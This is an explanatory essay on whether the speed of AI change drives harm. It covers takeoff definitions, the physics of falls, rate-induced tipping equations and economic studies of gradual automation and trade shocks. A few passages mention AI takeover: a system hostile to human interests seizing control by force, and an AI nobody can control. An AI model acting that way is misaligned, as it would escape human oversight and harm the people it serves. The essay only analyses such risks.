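# Sudden stops and gradual adjustment in AI: whether the speed of change determines the harm, and how to prepare

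## The question and its terms

According to an old joke, it isn't the fall that kills you, it's the sudden stop at the end. O'Toole (2025), in *Quip*, traced the line to an October 1853 story in an American magazine. In the story, Charlie Bates backs out of a bedroom window, drops ten or twelve feet to the pavement, and tells a passer-by that the fall was a trifle but the stop was "decidedly unpleasant". People often credit the joke to the novelist Douglas Adams, but they began doing so only after he died. The Week's *How to fall to your death and live to tell the tale* repeats it as a skydivers' joke.

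Applied to artificial intelligence (AI), the joke becomes the claim that harm to people depends on how fast a change comes, not on its total size. On this view, a society could absorb an enormous change from AI over fifty years but break under a much smaller one that arrived in a month.

Speed alone cannot determine the harm, because a tiny change does little damage at any speed. It is worth testing whether an abrupt change does more harm than a gradual adjustment of the same size, and if so, how much more. A gradual adjustment spreads the change over enough time for people and institutions to respond as it happens.

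### Two readings of the joke

The joke fits AI in two ways, and it is easy to slide from one to the other without noticing.

In one reading, the fall is the years in which AI systems get steadily better and nothing terrible happens. The pavement is the abrupt arrival of very powerful AI, when within weeks or months these systems outstrip people at nearly everything and nobody has time to find and fix their flaws. This is why people who worry about AI usually prefer it to arrive slowly. The essay *how do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* describes and partly supports that preference, but questions whether the slow route is safer in every respect.

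In the other reading, the fall is society's growing reliance on AI, and the pavement is an abrupt end to that AI. Companies hand work to AI systems, the people who used to do it move on or retire, and fewer newcomers learn it. This does little harm while the systems keep running, and the damage comes when they stop.

A halt to AI development would soften the harm under the first reading but might contribute to it under the second. So someone who warns against "a sudden stop" could be arguing for a halt or against one, and it helps to ask which. Both worries can also be right at once, because a very fast arrival would leave little time to keep human skills in reserve.

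People already rely on AI. As of December 2026, more than a billion people use it, and AI systems often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They also write most of the code at the leading AI companies, so a stop would now interrupt AI development as well as use.

### Training, deployment and compute

An AI company first trains a model and then deploys it. In training, computers repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers, using huge amounts of text and other data, until it performs well. Deployment means putting the trained model into products and running it for users.

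Both stages need compute. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, defines compute as the processing power, hardware and capacity required to develop and run AI systems. In practice, a company buys chips, data centres and electricity. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on proposals for slowing AI, cites an estimate that the compute used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, roughly quadrupling each year.

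A frontier AI company divides its compute among serving customers, which the field calls inference, capability research, which produces stronger models, and safety research, which makes models less likely to cause harm. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical study of agreements to restrain AI, assumes that a company going at full speed puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety research, and the remaining 45 percent into serving customers.

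Because of this division, one part of the business can stop while another continues. A ban on training stronger models would leave existing models running, and it might free up chips to run more of them. A company that withdrew a popular product could use the freed chips for research.

### Three kinds of stop

A sudden stop is an abrupt end to something people have come to rely on. With AI, that something can be investment, use or development.

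The market falls of November 2026 are a partial example for investment. The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026) reports an estimate by the news agency AFP that seven of the largest American technology companies lost more than 4 trillion dollars of market value in a month and a half. By November 25 the main index of chip shares was more than 43 percent below its June record, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026). The yield on bonds from CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing capacity, had risen to almost 18 percent, a sign that lenders doubted they would be repaid.

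A stop in investment would require investors and lenders to quit paying for new chips and data centres, and they hadn't yet done so when share prices fell. In the same fortnight, the AI company Anthropic raised 91 billion dollars by listing its shares, and the server maker Dell increased its forecasts for the third time that year.

Use of an AI system can stop even when the technology has not got worse. Suppose a group of hospitals uses an AI system to write up every consultation, and the supplier goes bankrupt on a Friday. On Monday the doctors have to write their own notes with no extra time, and the younger ones have had little practice. A court order, a cyberattack or a long power cut could have the same effect.

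Development stops when companies no longer train more capable models. A deliberate stop is usually called a pause. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a race between AI companies and includes a 12-month pause just as AI begins to automate AI research. The model assumes that the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent at full speed and 40 percent after such a pause. Because both figures are assumptions, they aren't evidence that a pause would work.

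Any one of these stops can happen without the others. While AI shares were collapsing, models kept improving, and Google was releasing new ones at an unusual pace. UA.News' *Nasdaq loses 2026 gains amid AI stock sell-off* (2026) cites JPMorgan analysts as saying that Google had introduced three versions of its Gemini 4 model, named Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, within a month.

Still, one stop can help cause another. Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026) reports that AI and chip shares fell around the world when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in September 2026. Chip shares recovered within about a week, but the call alone had briefly unsettled investment. Trouble could also spread from investment to use. If a company like CoreWeave could no longer borrow and had to close, its customers would need to find other chips quickly.

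### Rate, size and duration

Rate is how fast something changes, size is how much it changes in total, and duration is how long people are exposed to the change. Suppose a landlord raises a tenant's rent from 1,000 dollars a month to 1,600. The size of the change is 600 dollars. The rate depends on whether the rent rises by the full amount in January or by 50 dollars every month from January to December. The duration is the number of months in which the tenant pays more than before.

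By the end of the year, the tenant who faced the jump has paid 7,200 dollars extra (12 × 600), while the tenant with the gradual rise has paid 3,900 (50 + 100 + … + 600). The second tenant is better off in two ways, having had time to find a flatmate or a cheaper flat and having paid less. Only the time to respond is a benefit of gradual adjustment in the strict sense. The smaller bill comes from spending fewer months at the high rent. An argument that slow change is gentler can easily rely on the smaller bill while seeming to be about the time to respond.

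Savings or a lease that required three months' notice would help the tenant who faced the jump. Both are buffers. A buffer is anything that gives people more time to absorb a change.

### Takeoff

Takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, distinguishes this from what the field calls timelines, meaning when human-level AI might arrive. The chapter also separates speed from continuity. Progress can be very fast and still follow a smooth, predictable curve, or slow overall with a few unexpected jumps.

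The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the best-known scale in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months to years, and a slow one decades to centuries. Bostrom also wrote down what the speed depends on, in an equation that *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to the book, reproduces:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

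Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Arguments for a fast takeoff usually start with optimization power. Once AI systems can do AI research, each improvement adds to the effort available for the next one, a loop known as recursive self-improvement. Arguments for a slow takeoff often start with recalcitrance, which rises when the easy improvements run out or experiments have to wait for chips.

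Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, divide the scale differently. They call a takeoff fast if it takes months, weeks or days, and slow if it takes years or decades. Their division is more useful for planning, because governments can act within years but can do almost nothing in weeks. The labels do cause confusion, though, since a three-year takeoff is slow by their definition and moderate by Bostrom's.

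Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2018 to define takeoff speed by the growth of the world economy. Takeoff is slow, by his definition, if world output completes a doubling within some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. At the current rate of growth, a doubling takes about 24 years, according to Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023). Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would bring great upheaval.

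The test is whether there is a stage in between. If output grows by 3 percent a year until 2035 and then doubles within twelve months, the takeoff is fast. If output had already doubled between 2031 and 2035, before the one-year doubling, the takeoff would count as slow, and the world would have had about four years in which AI was plainly transforming the economy but the steepest growth had not begun.

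Daniel Kokotajlo, in a study for the research group AI Impacts, applied the test to history by asking whether the economy has ever doubled in some number of years without first doubling within a period four times as long. He found two apparent cases, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. Estimates for those periods are very rough. The Industrial Revolution was slow by this measure.

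The post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out a weakness in the test. If AI starts as a small part of the economy and grows much faster than the rest, world output may hardly change until AI is close to transforming everything. The output figures would then show a fast takeoff even though engineers had seen years of steady progress.

A slow takeoff could still begin soon. Christiano has argued that slow takeoff means AI affects the world sooner, because weaker systems change a great deal before the strongest ones exist. Yudkowsky (2021), who had long argued for fast takeoff, called that phrasing disingenuous and replied that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large effects to come later, counted from today. They disagreed partly about the point from which to measure time.

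### What "speed" can mean

Arguments about AI use the word "speed" for several different things.

Speed can mean how fast the systems act. *The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of AI smarter than humans, notes that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and that AI already produces text and code far faster than any person.

The speed of change can mean how fast the systems improve, which is the speed that takeoff refers to. Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, stressed that takeoff speed is the rate of change of the systems' intelligence, not of the world around us. Sarma concluded that a takeoff of hours or days would be better than a gradual one, since more intelligent systems would change the world with more care. That follows only if the systems are correctly designed from the start,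 which people who fear a fast takeoff doubt.

Speed can also mean how fast society changes. Sarma and colleagues cite research showing that productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. ChatGPT, by contrast, reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. But signing up for a chatbot changes much less than rebuilding a factory does, so ChatGPT's fast uptake doesn't show that AI will avoid the delays seen with electricity. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* adds another meaning, the speed at which AI produces other new technologies, such as weapons.

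These speeds can differ. Davidson describes a case in which AI improves very quickly but regulation and safety worries keep it out of the economy, and those barriers give way only over decades. In the opposite case, rules keep AI from having almost any economic effect until a system hostile to human interests seizes control by force. Anyone claiming that speed causes harm therefore has to specify which speed. The relevant speed for job losses is how fast employers adopt AI, while for keeping control of AI systems it is how fast the systems improve, and there may be no economic warning of that improvement.

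AI Impacts compares the danger with driving. A car's stopping distance includes the distance it covers before the driver reacts, so even perfect brakes don't help if the obstacle appears too late. AI Impacts also lists the objection that AI would probably speed up the detection of threats and the response to them. If so, we can judge little from the pace of change without knowing how fast people can respond. For example, a legislature that needs three years to pass a law can respond in time to a change that takes twenty years, but not to one that takes a single year.

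## When speed matters more than size: falls and two simple models

The joke about falling is partly right. A falling person is not hurt until they hit the ground, but the height of the fall determines how fast they are moving on impact.

### Height and stopping distance

Someone who falls from a height h lands at a speed of √(2gh), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. If they come to rest over a distance d, they slow down at an average rate of gh/d. In multiples of gravity, then,

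average deceleration = height fallen / stopping distance

Someone who falls 10 metres onto packed earth and stops in 5 centimetres decelerates at an average of 10 / 0.05 = 200 g for about seven thousandths of a second. If they land on a stunt airbag that gives way by 2 metres, they decelerate at an average of 5 g for nearly a third of a second. They land at 14 metres per second in both cases, but the earth stops them with forty times the force.

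The ratio also explains how people can die from slipping on a pavement. A standing person's head falls about 1.7 metres. If the skull and concrete together give way by 5 millimetres, the head decelerates at an average of about 340 g.

In 1942 Hugh De Haven, a pioneer of crash safety, published an analysis of eight people who had survived falls, most of them from 50 to 150 feet (15 to 46 metres). Weird Universe's *Longest fall without a parachute* (2021) reprints Newsweek's summary. A woman of 42 fell 55 feet onto packed garden soil, landing on her side and back and leaving a hollow 4 inches deep. She got up and said, "Six stories and not even hurt." Another woman fell 74 feet, face down, onto an iron bar and a skylight. She bent the bar by 13 inches and climbed in through a nearby window with a cut forehead and sore ribs. Dividing height by stopping distance gives an average deceleration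 of about 165 g for the first woman and 68 g for the second, who fell 19 feet further.

The ratio gives only the average force, and the peak can be much higher. A third woman fell seventeen floors onto a metal ventilator box, crushed it by 18 inches, and broke both arms and a leg. At 3 metres a floor, the ratio is about 110, but Newsweek put the force at more than 200 times gravity.

De Haven noticed that in each case something had given way under the person, and that the blow had spread over a large area of the body. He concluded that people can withstand about 200 g for a very short time if the force acts across the body and not along it. He also concluded that aircraft and cars could protect their occupants far better with structures that soften an impact and spread the pressure. In 1946, according to Scroll.in, he showed that a cushion an inch and a half thick would save eggs dropped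 from 150 feet. This work helped persuade manufacturers to include seat belts in their designs. In a crash at the same speed, seat belts and a front that crumples let the people inside stop over a longer distance.

People still survive falls like these. *35 m Vertical Free Fall*, a medical case report, describes a patient who fell about 13 storeys onto a toilet container and broke through its roof of thin steel, foam and chipboard. The patient needed resuscitation but was well enough to start rehabilitation after 21 days.

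The harm from a fall depends on more than height and stopping distance. McKenney (1970), in *Human Tolerance to Abrupt Accelerations*, listed five things that determine what a body can take: the magnitude of the acceleration, its duration, how quickly it builds up, its direction, and how well the person is strapped in. These can work against one another. Snyder (1965), in *Survival of High-Velocity Free-Falls in Water*, estimated that a person who hits water at 80 feet per second (about 24 metres per second) takes 43 g when landing feet first but 300 g when landing flat. A flat landing spreads the force over more of the body, which helped De Haven's survivors, but in water it also shortens the stopping distance, from roughly 70 centimetres to 10, calculated from Snyder's figures.

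### Why height still counts

De Haven chose only people who had lived, so his cases can't show how often people survive such falls. *Human survivability of extreme impacts in free fall* (Snyder, 1963) has the same limit, because it covers 137 survivors selected from some 12,000 recorded falls. Among the 44 people in Snyder's later study of falls into water, those who landed faster did not have worse injuries. But the sample included nobody killed by the fall, so this is weaker support for the joke than it seems. Few of the survivors had hit the water at more than 100 feet per second, the speed of a 186-foot fall.

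Hospital records can hide the effect of height in much the same way. In three earlier studies of patients who reached hospital, between 1 and 9 percent died, and one of the studies concluded that height was a poor predictor of injury. *Prognostic factors in victims of falls from height* (Lapostolle, Gere and colleagues, 2005) instead counted everyone whom emergency doctors attended at the scene in a district near Paris. Of 287 people who had fallen at least 3 metres, 97 died, 70 percent of them before reaching hospital. Those who died had fallen a median of five floors, and the survivors two.

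Each extra floor multiplied the odds of death by 1.24, after the researchers allowed for age, the surface and the part of the body that landed first. Landing on hard ground rather than soft ground multiplied the odds by 2.7, about the same as falling from four or five floors higher. The comparison is rough, because the doctors judged the surfaces by eye and the data fit any multiplier for hard ground between 1 and 7.

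A fall of six storeys onto concrete kills almost every adult, according to Warner and Demling's *The pathophysiology of free-fall injury* (1986). Treatment can raise the survivable height a little. In *Some patients live after trauma* (2017), Smith, Amberger and colleagues found that half of patients die after a fall of 48 feet, up from about 40 feet in older studies, and credited better imaging and critical care. They used one hospital's records, which may have missed people who died at the scene. *Falls from Height*, a single-centre study, found that height predicted death among patients in general but not among the elderly, perhaps because a short fall is enough to kill someone frail.

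At great heights, the distance of the fall stops mattering, because air resistance limits a falling body to about 120 miles per hour. Lapostolle and colleagues mention an American pilot who jumped from 7,320 metres during the Second World War, landed in pine forest and snow, and survived. The pilot hit the trees no faster than someone who had fallen a tenth as far.

Below that limit, doubling the height raises the force as much as halving the stopping distance does. The joke rings true because stopping distances vary so much. Going from a one-metre fall to a fifty-metre fall multiplies the force by fifty, but going from 2 metres of airbag to half a centimetre of concrete multiplies it by four hundred. Whether speed or size explains more of the harm from AI will likewise depend on how much each can vary in practice. If AI will transform the economy to about the same extent whatever anyone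 does, but could take either three years or thirty, people can affect the harm mostly by changing the speed.

### Costs that rise faster than the change

Economists usually explain the advantage of gradual adjustment by assuming that each extra bit of change within a year costs more than the last. *Nonlinear Fiscal Transitions and the Dynamics of Public Expenditure Reform* (2026) models governments that want to reorganise their spending, with one cost that grows with the square of the yearly change and another that grows with its cube. Even a government that wants to reach its new budget immediately moves in steps, because a single jump would cost too much.

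With only the square, the arithmetic is short. Let the cost in any year be c times the square of that year's change. Spreading a total change D evenly over T years means changing by D/T each year, so

total cost = T × c(D/T)² = cD²/T

Suppose AI takes over the work of 10,000 clerical workers in one region, and they all need retraining. Retraining 1,000 of them in a year costs 5 million dollars, because the local colleges have room for that many. Retraining 2,000 in a year costs four times as much, because the colleges have to hire teachers away from other jobs and rent buildings at short notice. These figures are invented, but they follow the formula:

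| Workers | Years | Cost per year | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | $5 million | $50 million |
| 10,000 | 5 | $20 million | $100 million |
| 10,000 | 1 | $500 million | $500 million |
| 20,000 | 10 | $20 million | $200 million |
| 20,000 | 20 | $5 million | $100 million |

Doubling the number of workers quadruples the total cost, while halving the time only doubles it. So size affects the cost more than time does, even in a model that economists use to argue for going slowly. A region with 20,000 workers to retrain would need 40 years to keep its total cost to 50 million dollars.

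Doubling the size of a change still adds more to the total cost than halving the time, however steeply the yearly cost rises with the yearly change. If the yearly cost grows with the cube of the yearly change, halving the time multiplies the total by four and doubling the size multiplies it by eight. But if each worker costs the same to retrain no matter how many there are, the total is that price times the number of workers, and speed makes no difference. Sometimes a faster change is even cheaper. A firm that switches to a new computer system over a weekend doesn't have to run two systems side by side for a year.

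The case for gradual adjustment therefore depends on costs rising faster than the change. *Nonlinear Fiscal Transitions* assumes this but does not measure it. Its formula also leaves out everything that gets worse with waiting, so under it a thousand-year transition is always better than a hundred-year one.

Speed matters much more if there is a limit on what people can bear in one year. The yearly cost depends only on the rate, D/T. If the region goes bankrupt when it has to spend more than 15 million dollars in a year, it can retrain any number of workers at 1,000 a year. At 2,000 a year it goes bankrupt in the first year, whether it has 10,000 or 20,000 workers to retrain.

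### Conditions that move too fast to follow

Mathematicians who study the climate and ecosystems call this kind of failure rate-induced tipping. A system breaks down because conditions change faster than it can follow, even though it could survive each condition by itself. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) describes the mechanism and gives simple examples.

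In the simplest model, a system facing steady change trails behind by a lag equal to the rate of change divided by the speed at which the system recovers, and it fails if the lag gets too large. Suppose a regulator closes the gap between its rules and the technology at a rate of 50 percent a year. If the technology moves by 1 unit a year, the rules settle 2 units behind it (1 / 0.5). If the technology moves by 2 units a year, the lag approaches 4 units. A regulator that can cope with a lag of 3 units can therefore manage the slower pace indefinitely but eventually fails at the faster one.

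In that example the limit of 3 is put in by hand. Ashwin and colleagues also give an equation in which the limit comes from the system's own behaviour:

dx/dt = (x + L)² − m

Here x is the state of the system, dx/dt is how fast that state changes, L stands for outside conditions, and m is a fixed positive number that reflects how strongly the system can pull itself back. (Ashwin and colleagues write λ for L and μ for m.)

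With m = 1 and L held at 0, the system rests at x = −1, where the right-hand side is zero. It returns there after a small push, but if a push takes it beyond x = +1, x grows without limit and the system has failed. If L is held at 5 instead, the resting point is −6 and the point of no return is −4. The two points are 2 apart at any fixed L, so no value of L makes the system less safe by itself.

Next let L rise steadily at a rate r, so that the resting place keeps moving and the system has to chase it. It is easier to follow the system's position relative to the moving conditions, y = x + L. Since y changes at the rate of x plus the rate of L,

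dy/dt = y² − m + r

The system can settle at a constant distance behind the moving conditions only if the right-hand side can be zero, which requires y² = m − r. A square can't be negative, so a stable resting state exists only if r is below the critical rate, m.

With m = 1 and r = 0.9, y settles at about −0.32. The system began at y = −1, so it has fallen 0.68 behind, and it falls no further whether L rises by 10 or by 10 million. When L stops rising, the system returns to −1, so at this speed it recovers from a rise of any size.

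At r = 2 the equation becomes dy/dt = y² + 1. The right-hand side is always positive, so y never settles. It climbs from −1 and reaches +1 after π/2 units of time, or about 1.57, by which point L has risen by 2 × 1.57 = 3.14. If L stops rising before then, the system recovers, and if L goes further, the system fails. An instant jump gives the system no time to move at all, so it fails once the jump exceeds 2, the whole distance from −1 to +1. The same calculation works for other rates:

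| Rate at which L rises (m = 1) | Largest total change the system survives |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 8.8 |
| 2 | 3.14 |
| 5 | 2.32 |
| instant jump | 2 |

This equation supports the joke more strongly than the physics of falls or the arithmetic of retraining does, because all of the harm in it comes from speed. A change of any size is harmless below the critical rate. Above that rate, the system can fail even though it could have survived indefinitely in the conditions at every point from start to end. Size matters in the other two cases, since a longer fall is worse on any given surface, at least until air resistance stops the acceleration, and retraining more people costs more at any given pace.

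But real changes end, so size matters too. A total change of less than 2 does no lasting damage even if it is instant. Slowing down achieves little if the rate stays well above the critical one. Slowing from 5 to 2 only raises the survivable change from 2.32 to 3.14, while slowing from 1.1 to 0.9 removes the danger completely.

Many changes start gently, speed up and tail off. *Probability of noise- and rate-induced tipping* (2016) applies the same equation to a smooth rise of this kind. Its formula for the critical speed implies that the highest peak rate the system can survive is the total change divided by (the total change minus 2). The system can therefore survive a faster peak when the total change is smaller. The limit is 3 for a total change of 3, 1.5 for a total of 6, and about 1.02 for a total of 100.

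Random shocks lower the safe speed. At a steady rate of 0.9, the system never fails if nothing disturbs it, but its distance from the point of no return has shrunk from 2 to 0.63, so a shock it would normally survive can push it past that point. A bad starting position has a similar effect. Under the formula Ashwin and colleagues derive, a system still displaced to y = 0.5 by an earlier change has a critical rate of 0.75 instead of 1. A town that has just lost its main employer is in a comparable position when another employer starts to automate.

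A slight increase in speed can be enough to make a system fail. Ashwin and colleagues also tested a simple climate model that balances incoming sunlight against heat lost to space. They moved the planet's reflectivity between the same two settings at slightly different speeds. At a rate of 0.18 a year, the temperature returned to its stable value, but at 0.19 it diverged.

### A critical rate or a critical level

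Slowing down doesn't help every system that can tip. Some tip once conditions pass a critical level, whatever the speed of change. *Rate-Induced Tipping* (2021) lists several, including shallow lakes that lose their plants above a certain concentration of nutrients and power grids that black out above a certain load. For such a system, a slower change usually just postpones the failure. Sometimes a slower change is worse, because a system can escape tipping if it spends only a short time past the threshold (Ritchie et al., 2023, *Rate-induced tipping in natural and human systems*).

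It is hard to tell from the outside which kind of threshold a system has. Researchers don't yet know whether real ecosystems respond to the size of a change, its rate or both, according to *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems* (2019), and ecosystems are among the most studied cases. The evidence for societies is even thinner. *Rate-Induced Transitions in Networked Complex Adaptive Systems* (2023) suggests that migration, shifts in public opinion and new technology could all move too fast for institutions to respond, but it bases this on an analogy with ecology, not on a measured critical rate.

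*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) presents a model whose main results concern a critical level rather than the speed of change. In the model, people who rely on AI lose the skill to work without it, which gives them more reason to rely on it. If that effect is strong enough, there are two stable states, one in which few people use AI and one in which most do. A group that has tipped into heavy use may stay there even if the conditions that pushed it there disappear, which is called hysteresis. If AI keeps improving until it passes the tipping point, slower improvement will only delay the switch. Fast change might add a risk of its own in such a system. The two states are a theoretical result, and nobody has yet shown that they exist in real workplaces.

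### When the speed claim holds

Slowing a change prevents harm only if people can adapt to it, adapting takes time, and they can live with the end result.

Where people can't adapt, the harm depends only on the size of the change. In the tipping equation, a system stuck at x = −1 fails once L has risen by 2, whether that takes a day or a century. For jobs, showing that people can adapt means finding work that displaced workers can do and that AI won't soon learn to do. A typist could become a receptionist when word processors arrived, but that move is less useful if AI is learning to do both jobs.

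Speed also matters only if adaptation takes time, since no pace would be too fast if people could adjust overnight. There is some evidence that it does take time, at least for wages. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (2025) estimates that workers changing jobs absorbed about two-thirds of the effect of past automation over four decades, but would offset only about a third of the wage losses if AI reached the same scale by 2030. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), a stress test of rapid AI adoption, likewise treats speed as critical, because slow adoption gives institutions time to absorb job losses. It is explicitly not a forecast, though, and institutions may not use the time they have.

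Speed determines the harm only if the end state is liveable, and this condition is the easiest to overlook. The tipping equation meets it as long as m is positive, because every value of L then has a safe resting place. If the change also reduced m below zero, no resting place would exist and the system would fail at any speed. An AI system that nobody can control would be like that. A slow approach would give people more time to notice the danger and turn back, but if they continued, the outcome would be the same.

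Each condition has to be shown to hold for the particular change, not assumed because the change involves AI. An office that loses its AI writing software probably meets all three, because its staff can relearn how to write reports, they need a few months to do it, and the office ran well before it had the software. For the arrival of AI far more capable than people, even the first condition is in doubt.

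## What past economic changes show about speed

Economists have estimated how long two groups of American workers took to adapt to economic change. Workers in routine jobs that machines could take over and workers in factories that competed with Chinese imports both adjusted very slowly.

### Workers on islands

In *Optimal Gradualism*, Lehr and Restrepo (2024) model the economy as a set of islands. Each island is a kind of job, such as data entry or sewing cheap clothes, and at first they all pay the same wage. Then a new machine can do the work of a few islands, and it gets cheaper every year. Imports fit the same model, with foreign factories in place of the machine.

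A data-entry clerk can't charge more than the machine costs, so the clerk's wage falls along with the machine's price. Workers on the other islands gain because data entry has become cheaper. To join them, the clerk has to find an opening or learn a new skill, and in the model that chance comes at a constant rate. Eventually everyone has moved and earns more than before the machine existed, so all the harm comes from the wait.

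Nobody can directly observe how quickly workers leave declining jobs, so Lehr and Restrepo inferred the rate from pay. They used data from a 2016 study by Guido Matias Cortes, which followed people who held routine jobs in 1985. By 2007 their incomes had fallen 16 percent behind those of similar workers in other jobs. That was about 70 percent of the relative fall in pay for routine work, so few of them can have escaped it. The model reproduces that figure when only 2.7 percent of the remaining workers leave each year. For industries that faced Chinese imports, the rate is 1.8 percent.

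At those rates, half the workers would still be in the same place after 26 years in the first case and 38 in the second. In the model, 2 percent of workers retire each year and are replaced by newcomers who start on an undamaged island, which shortens the times for the group as a whole to about 15 and 18 years.

In the model, the income of workers whose routine jobs could be automated falls 12 percent between 1985 and 2000 and recovers by 2025. A clerk who was 25 in 1985 would be 65 by then. Everyone else's wages grow by 11 percent.

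The China trade shock hit fewer people much harder. American imports from China tripled within a few years. David Autor and colleagues studied earnings records from 1992 to 2007 and found that a manufacturing worker with average exposure to the new competition earned about half a year's pay less in total than one with no exposure. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that incomes fell by 30 percent for the workers whose products Chinese imports directly displaced, who made up 1.6 percent of the workforce.

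The best response in the model is a temporary tax on the new technology. Because the clerk's wage follows the machine's price, a 10 percent tax on the machine lets the clerk earn 10 percent more. Lehr and Restrepo put the best tax on automation at 7.5 to 10 percent for the first decade, before the government phases it out. Their more detailed results range from 7 to 16 percent, with higher taxes if workers can't share the risk of being stuck for a long time. They recommend a tax of 5 to 10 percent on Chinese imports.

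By slowing the change, these taxes remove the affected workers' whole loss from automation but only a modest part of the loss from trade. Without a tax, workers affected by automation lose the equivalent of 1 to 3 percent of their lifetime consumption. With the tax, they gain up to 1 percent, while other workers' 8 percent gain shrinks by one or two percentage points. Factory workers displaced by Chinese imports lose 9.5 to 12 percent without a tax and still lose up to 9 percent with one. An even slower path might have protected them better, but the tax in the model is set to balance their losses against everyone else's gains.

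### Taxing the machine or slowing its invention

Lehr and Restrepo found that slower technological progress would not have helped these workers enough to outweigh the losses from the delay. When they simulated the technology advancing at half the speed, without any tax, overall welfare fell by 0.42 percent for automation and 0.05 percent for Chinese imports.

An invented example shows why a tax and a delay differ. Suppose a machine costs 10 dollars an hour to run, and firms use it for 1,000 hours. Each extra dollar on the hourly price makes them cut 100 hours. A tax of 1 dollar an hour cuts use to 900 hours and raises 900 dollars, which the government can hand back to people. Society loses only the net savings from the 100 hours that firms gave up. Those were the least useful hours, worth an average of 50 cents more than they cost, so the loss is 50 dollars.

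Now suppose there is no tax, but engineers have made less progress, so the machine itself costs 11 dollars an hour to run. Firms again use it for 900 hours, and the clerks who compete with it get the same protection. But the extra 900 dollars is spent on electricity and parts, so nobody can hand it back, and the loss is 950 dollars.

| Extra cost per hour | Loss from a tax | Loss from slower progress |
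|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $12.50 | $487.50 |
| $1 | $50 | $950 |
| $2 | $200 | $1,800 |

Halving the tax cuts the loss it causes to a quarter, while halving the delay cuts the loss only to about half. Economists call the loss from the tax second-order and the loss from the delay first-order. A small tax causes very little loss, so some tax is always worth having if it helps people who are badly off. Even a short delay causes a loss roughly in proportion to its length, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how large the benefit is compared with that loss.

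In the model, faster progress always raises welfare if the government already has the best tax in place, because the tax can slow adoption whenever progress is too quick. Without a tax, faster progress can do harm, especially if displaced workers have to cut their spending sharply, if they move slowly, and if the technology makes most of its gains early. AI could plausibly meet all three conditions, so the 0.42 percent figure may not apply to it.

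The model also leaves out some reasons to go slowly. A worker's chance of moving doesn't depend on how many others are trying to move, whereas the retraining formula in the previous section assumes that crowding makes each move more expensive. Technology advances smoothly in the model, but actual job losses cluster in recessions. The model also doesn't include the possibility that the machines are dangerous. The result therefore doesn't weaken the case for slowing AI development because it might cause a catastrophe, but anyone who wants to slow it only to protect jobs has to explain why taxing adoption wouldn't work better.

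### Colombia's tariff cut

A government can choose the speed of a reform more easily than the speed of an invention. In 1990 Colombia's new president, César Gaviria, began opening the country to trade. Until then, tariffs and other barriers together added as much as 75 percent to the cost of imported manufactured goods. By 1992 they added 25 percent in most industries. Imports rose from 10 percent of national output in 1989 to 15 percent in 1993.

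Lehr and Restrepo estimate that about 3 percent of the workers in the affected industries could move each year. At that rate, the best reform makes a large immediate cut in tariffs and then removes the rest over decades. The cut Colombia made would have been right only if 20 percent of workers could move each year.

The displaced workers in Colombia, 3.4 percent of the workforce, lost the equivalent of 10 to 12 percent of their consumption. A slower reform would have spared them one or two percentage points and cost everyone else 0.1 to 0.2 percent. If the model is right, most of the harm came from the size of the reform, and its speed made the harm somewhat worse.

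Gaviria's government originally planned to reform gradually. It sped up because it feared that opponents would block a slow reform halfway, and that firms would not bother to reorganise if they doubted the reform would continue. The model assumes that the government will carry out whatever schedule it announces, so it leaves out both risks. The same risks apply to AI policy, because a ten-year plan to phase in automation protects workers only if later governments stick to it.

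### Why firms may automate too fast

Lehr and Restrepo's tax spreads the gains from automation more evenly but slightly reduces efficiency. Beraja and Zorzi (2022) argue in *Inefficient Automation* that slowing adoption can also make the economy more efficient, which would justify it even to a government that doesn't care about inequality.

The argument depends on workers being slow to move and unable to borrow. In the model, a displaced worker has to wait for an opening, spends time unemployed or retraining, and is permanently less productive in the new occupation. The worker expects to earn more later and would like to borrow until then, but banks rarely lend to people who have just lost their jobs.

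Suppose automating a task reduces what people can spend by 100 dollars this year and raises it by 120 dollars in five years, when the displaced workers have settled into new jobs. A firm that can borrow at 3 percent values the later sum at about 104 dollars today, so it automates the task. But if a worker who is behind on the rent and can't borrow discounts the future at 15 percent a year, the 120 dollars is worth only about 60 dollars to them today. If the worker could also borrow at 3 percent, both would value the later sum equally and the firm's decision would be efficient.

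Beraja and Zorzi say that firms are in effect too patient. The losses come early, when workers are short of cash, while much of the gain comes only after people have moved to other work. A tax on automation corrects this during the transition and is no longer justified once people have moved. In their simulations the welfare gains from the tax are large, even with unemployment benefits and progressive income taxes included.

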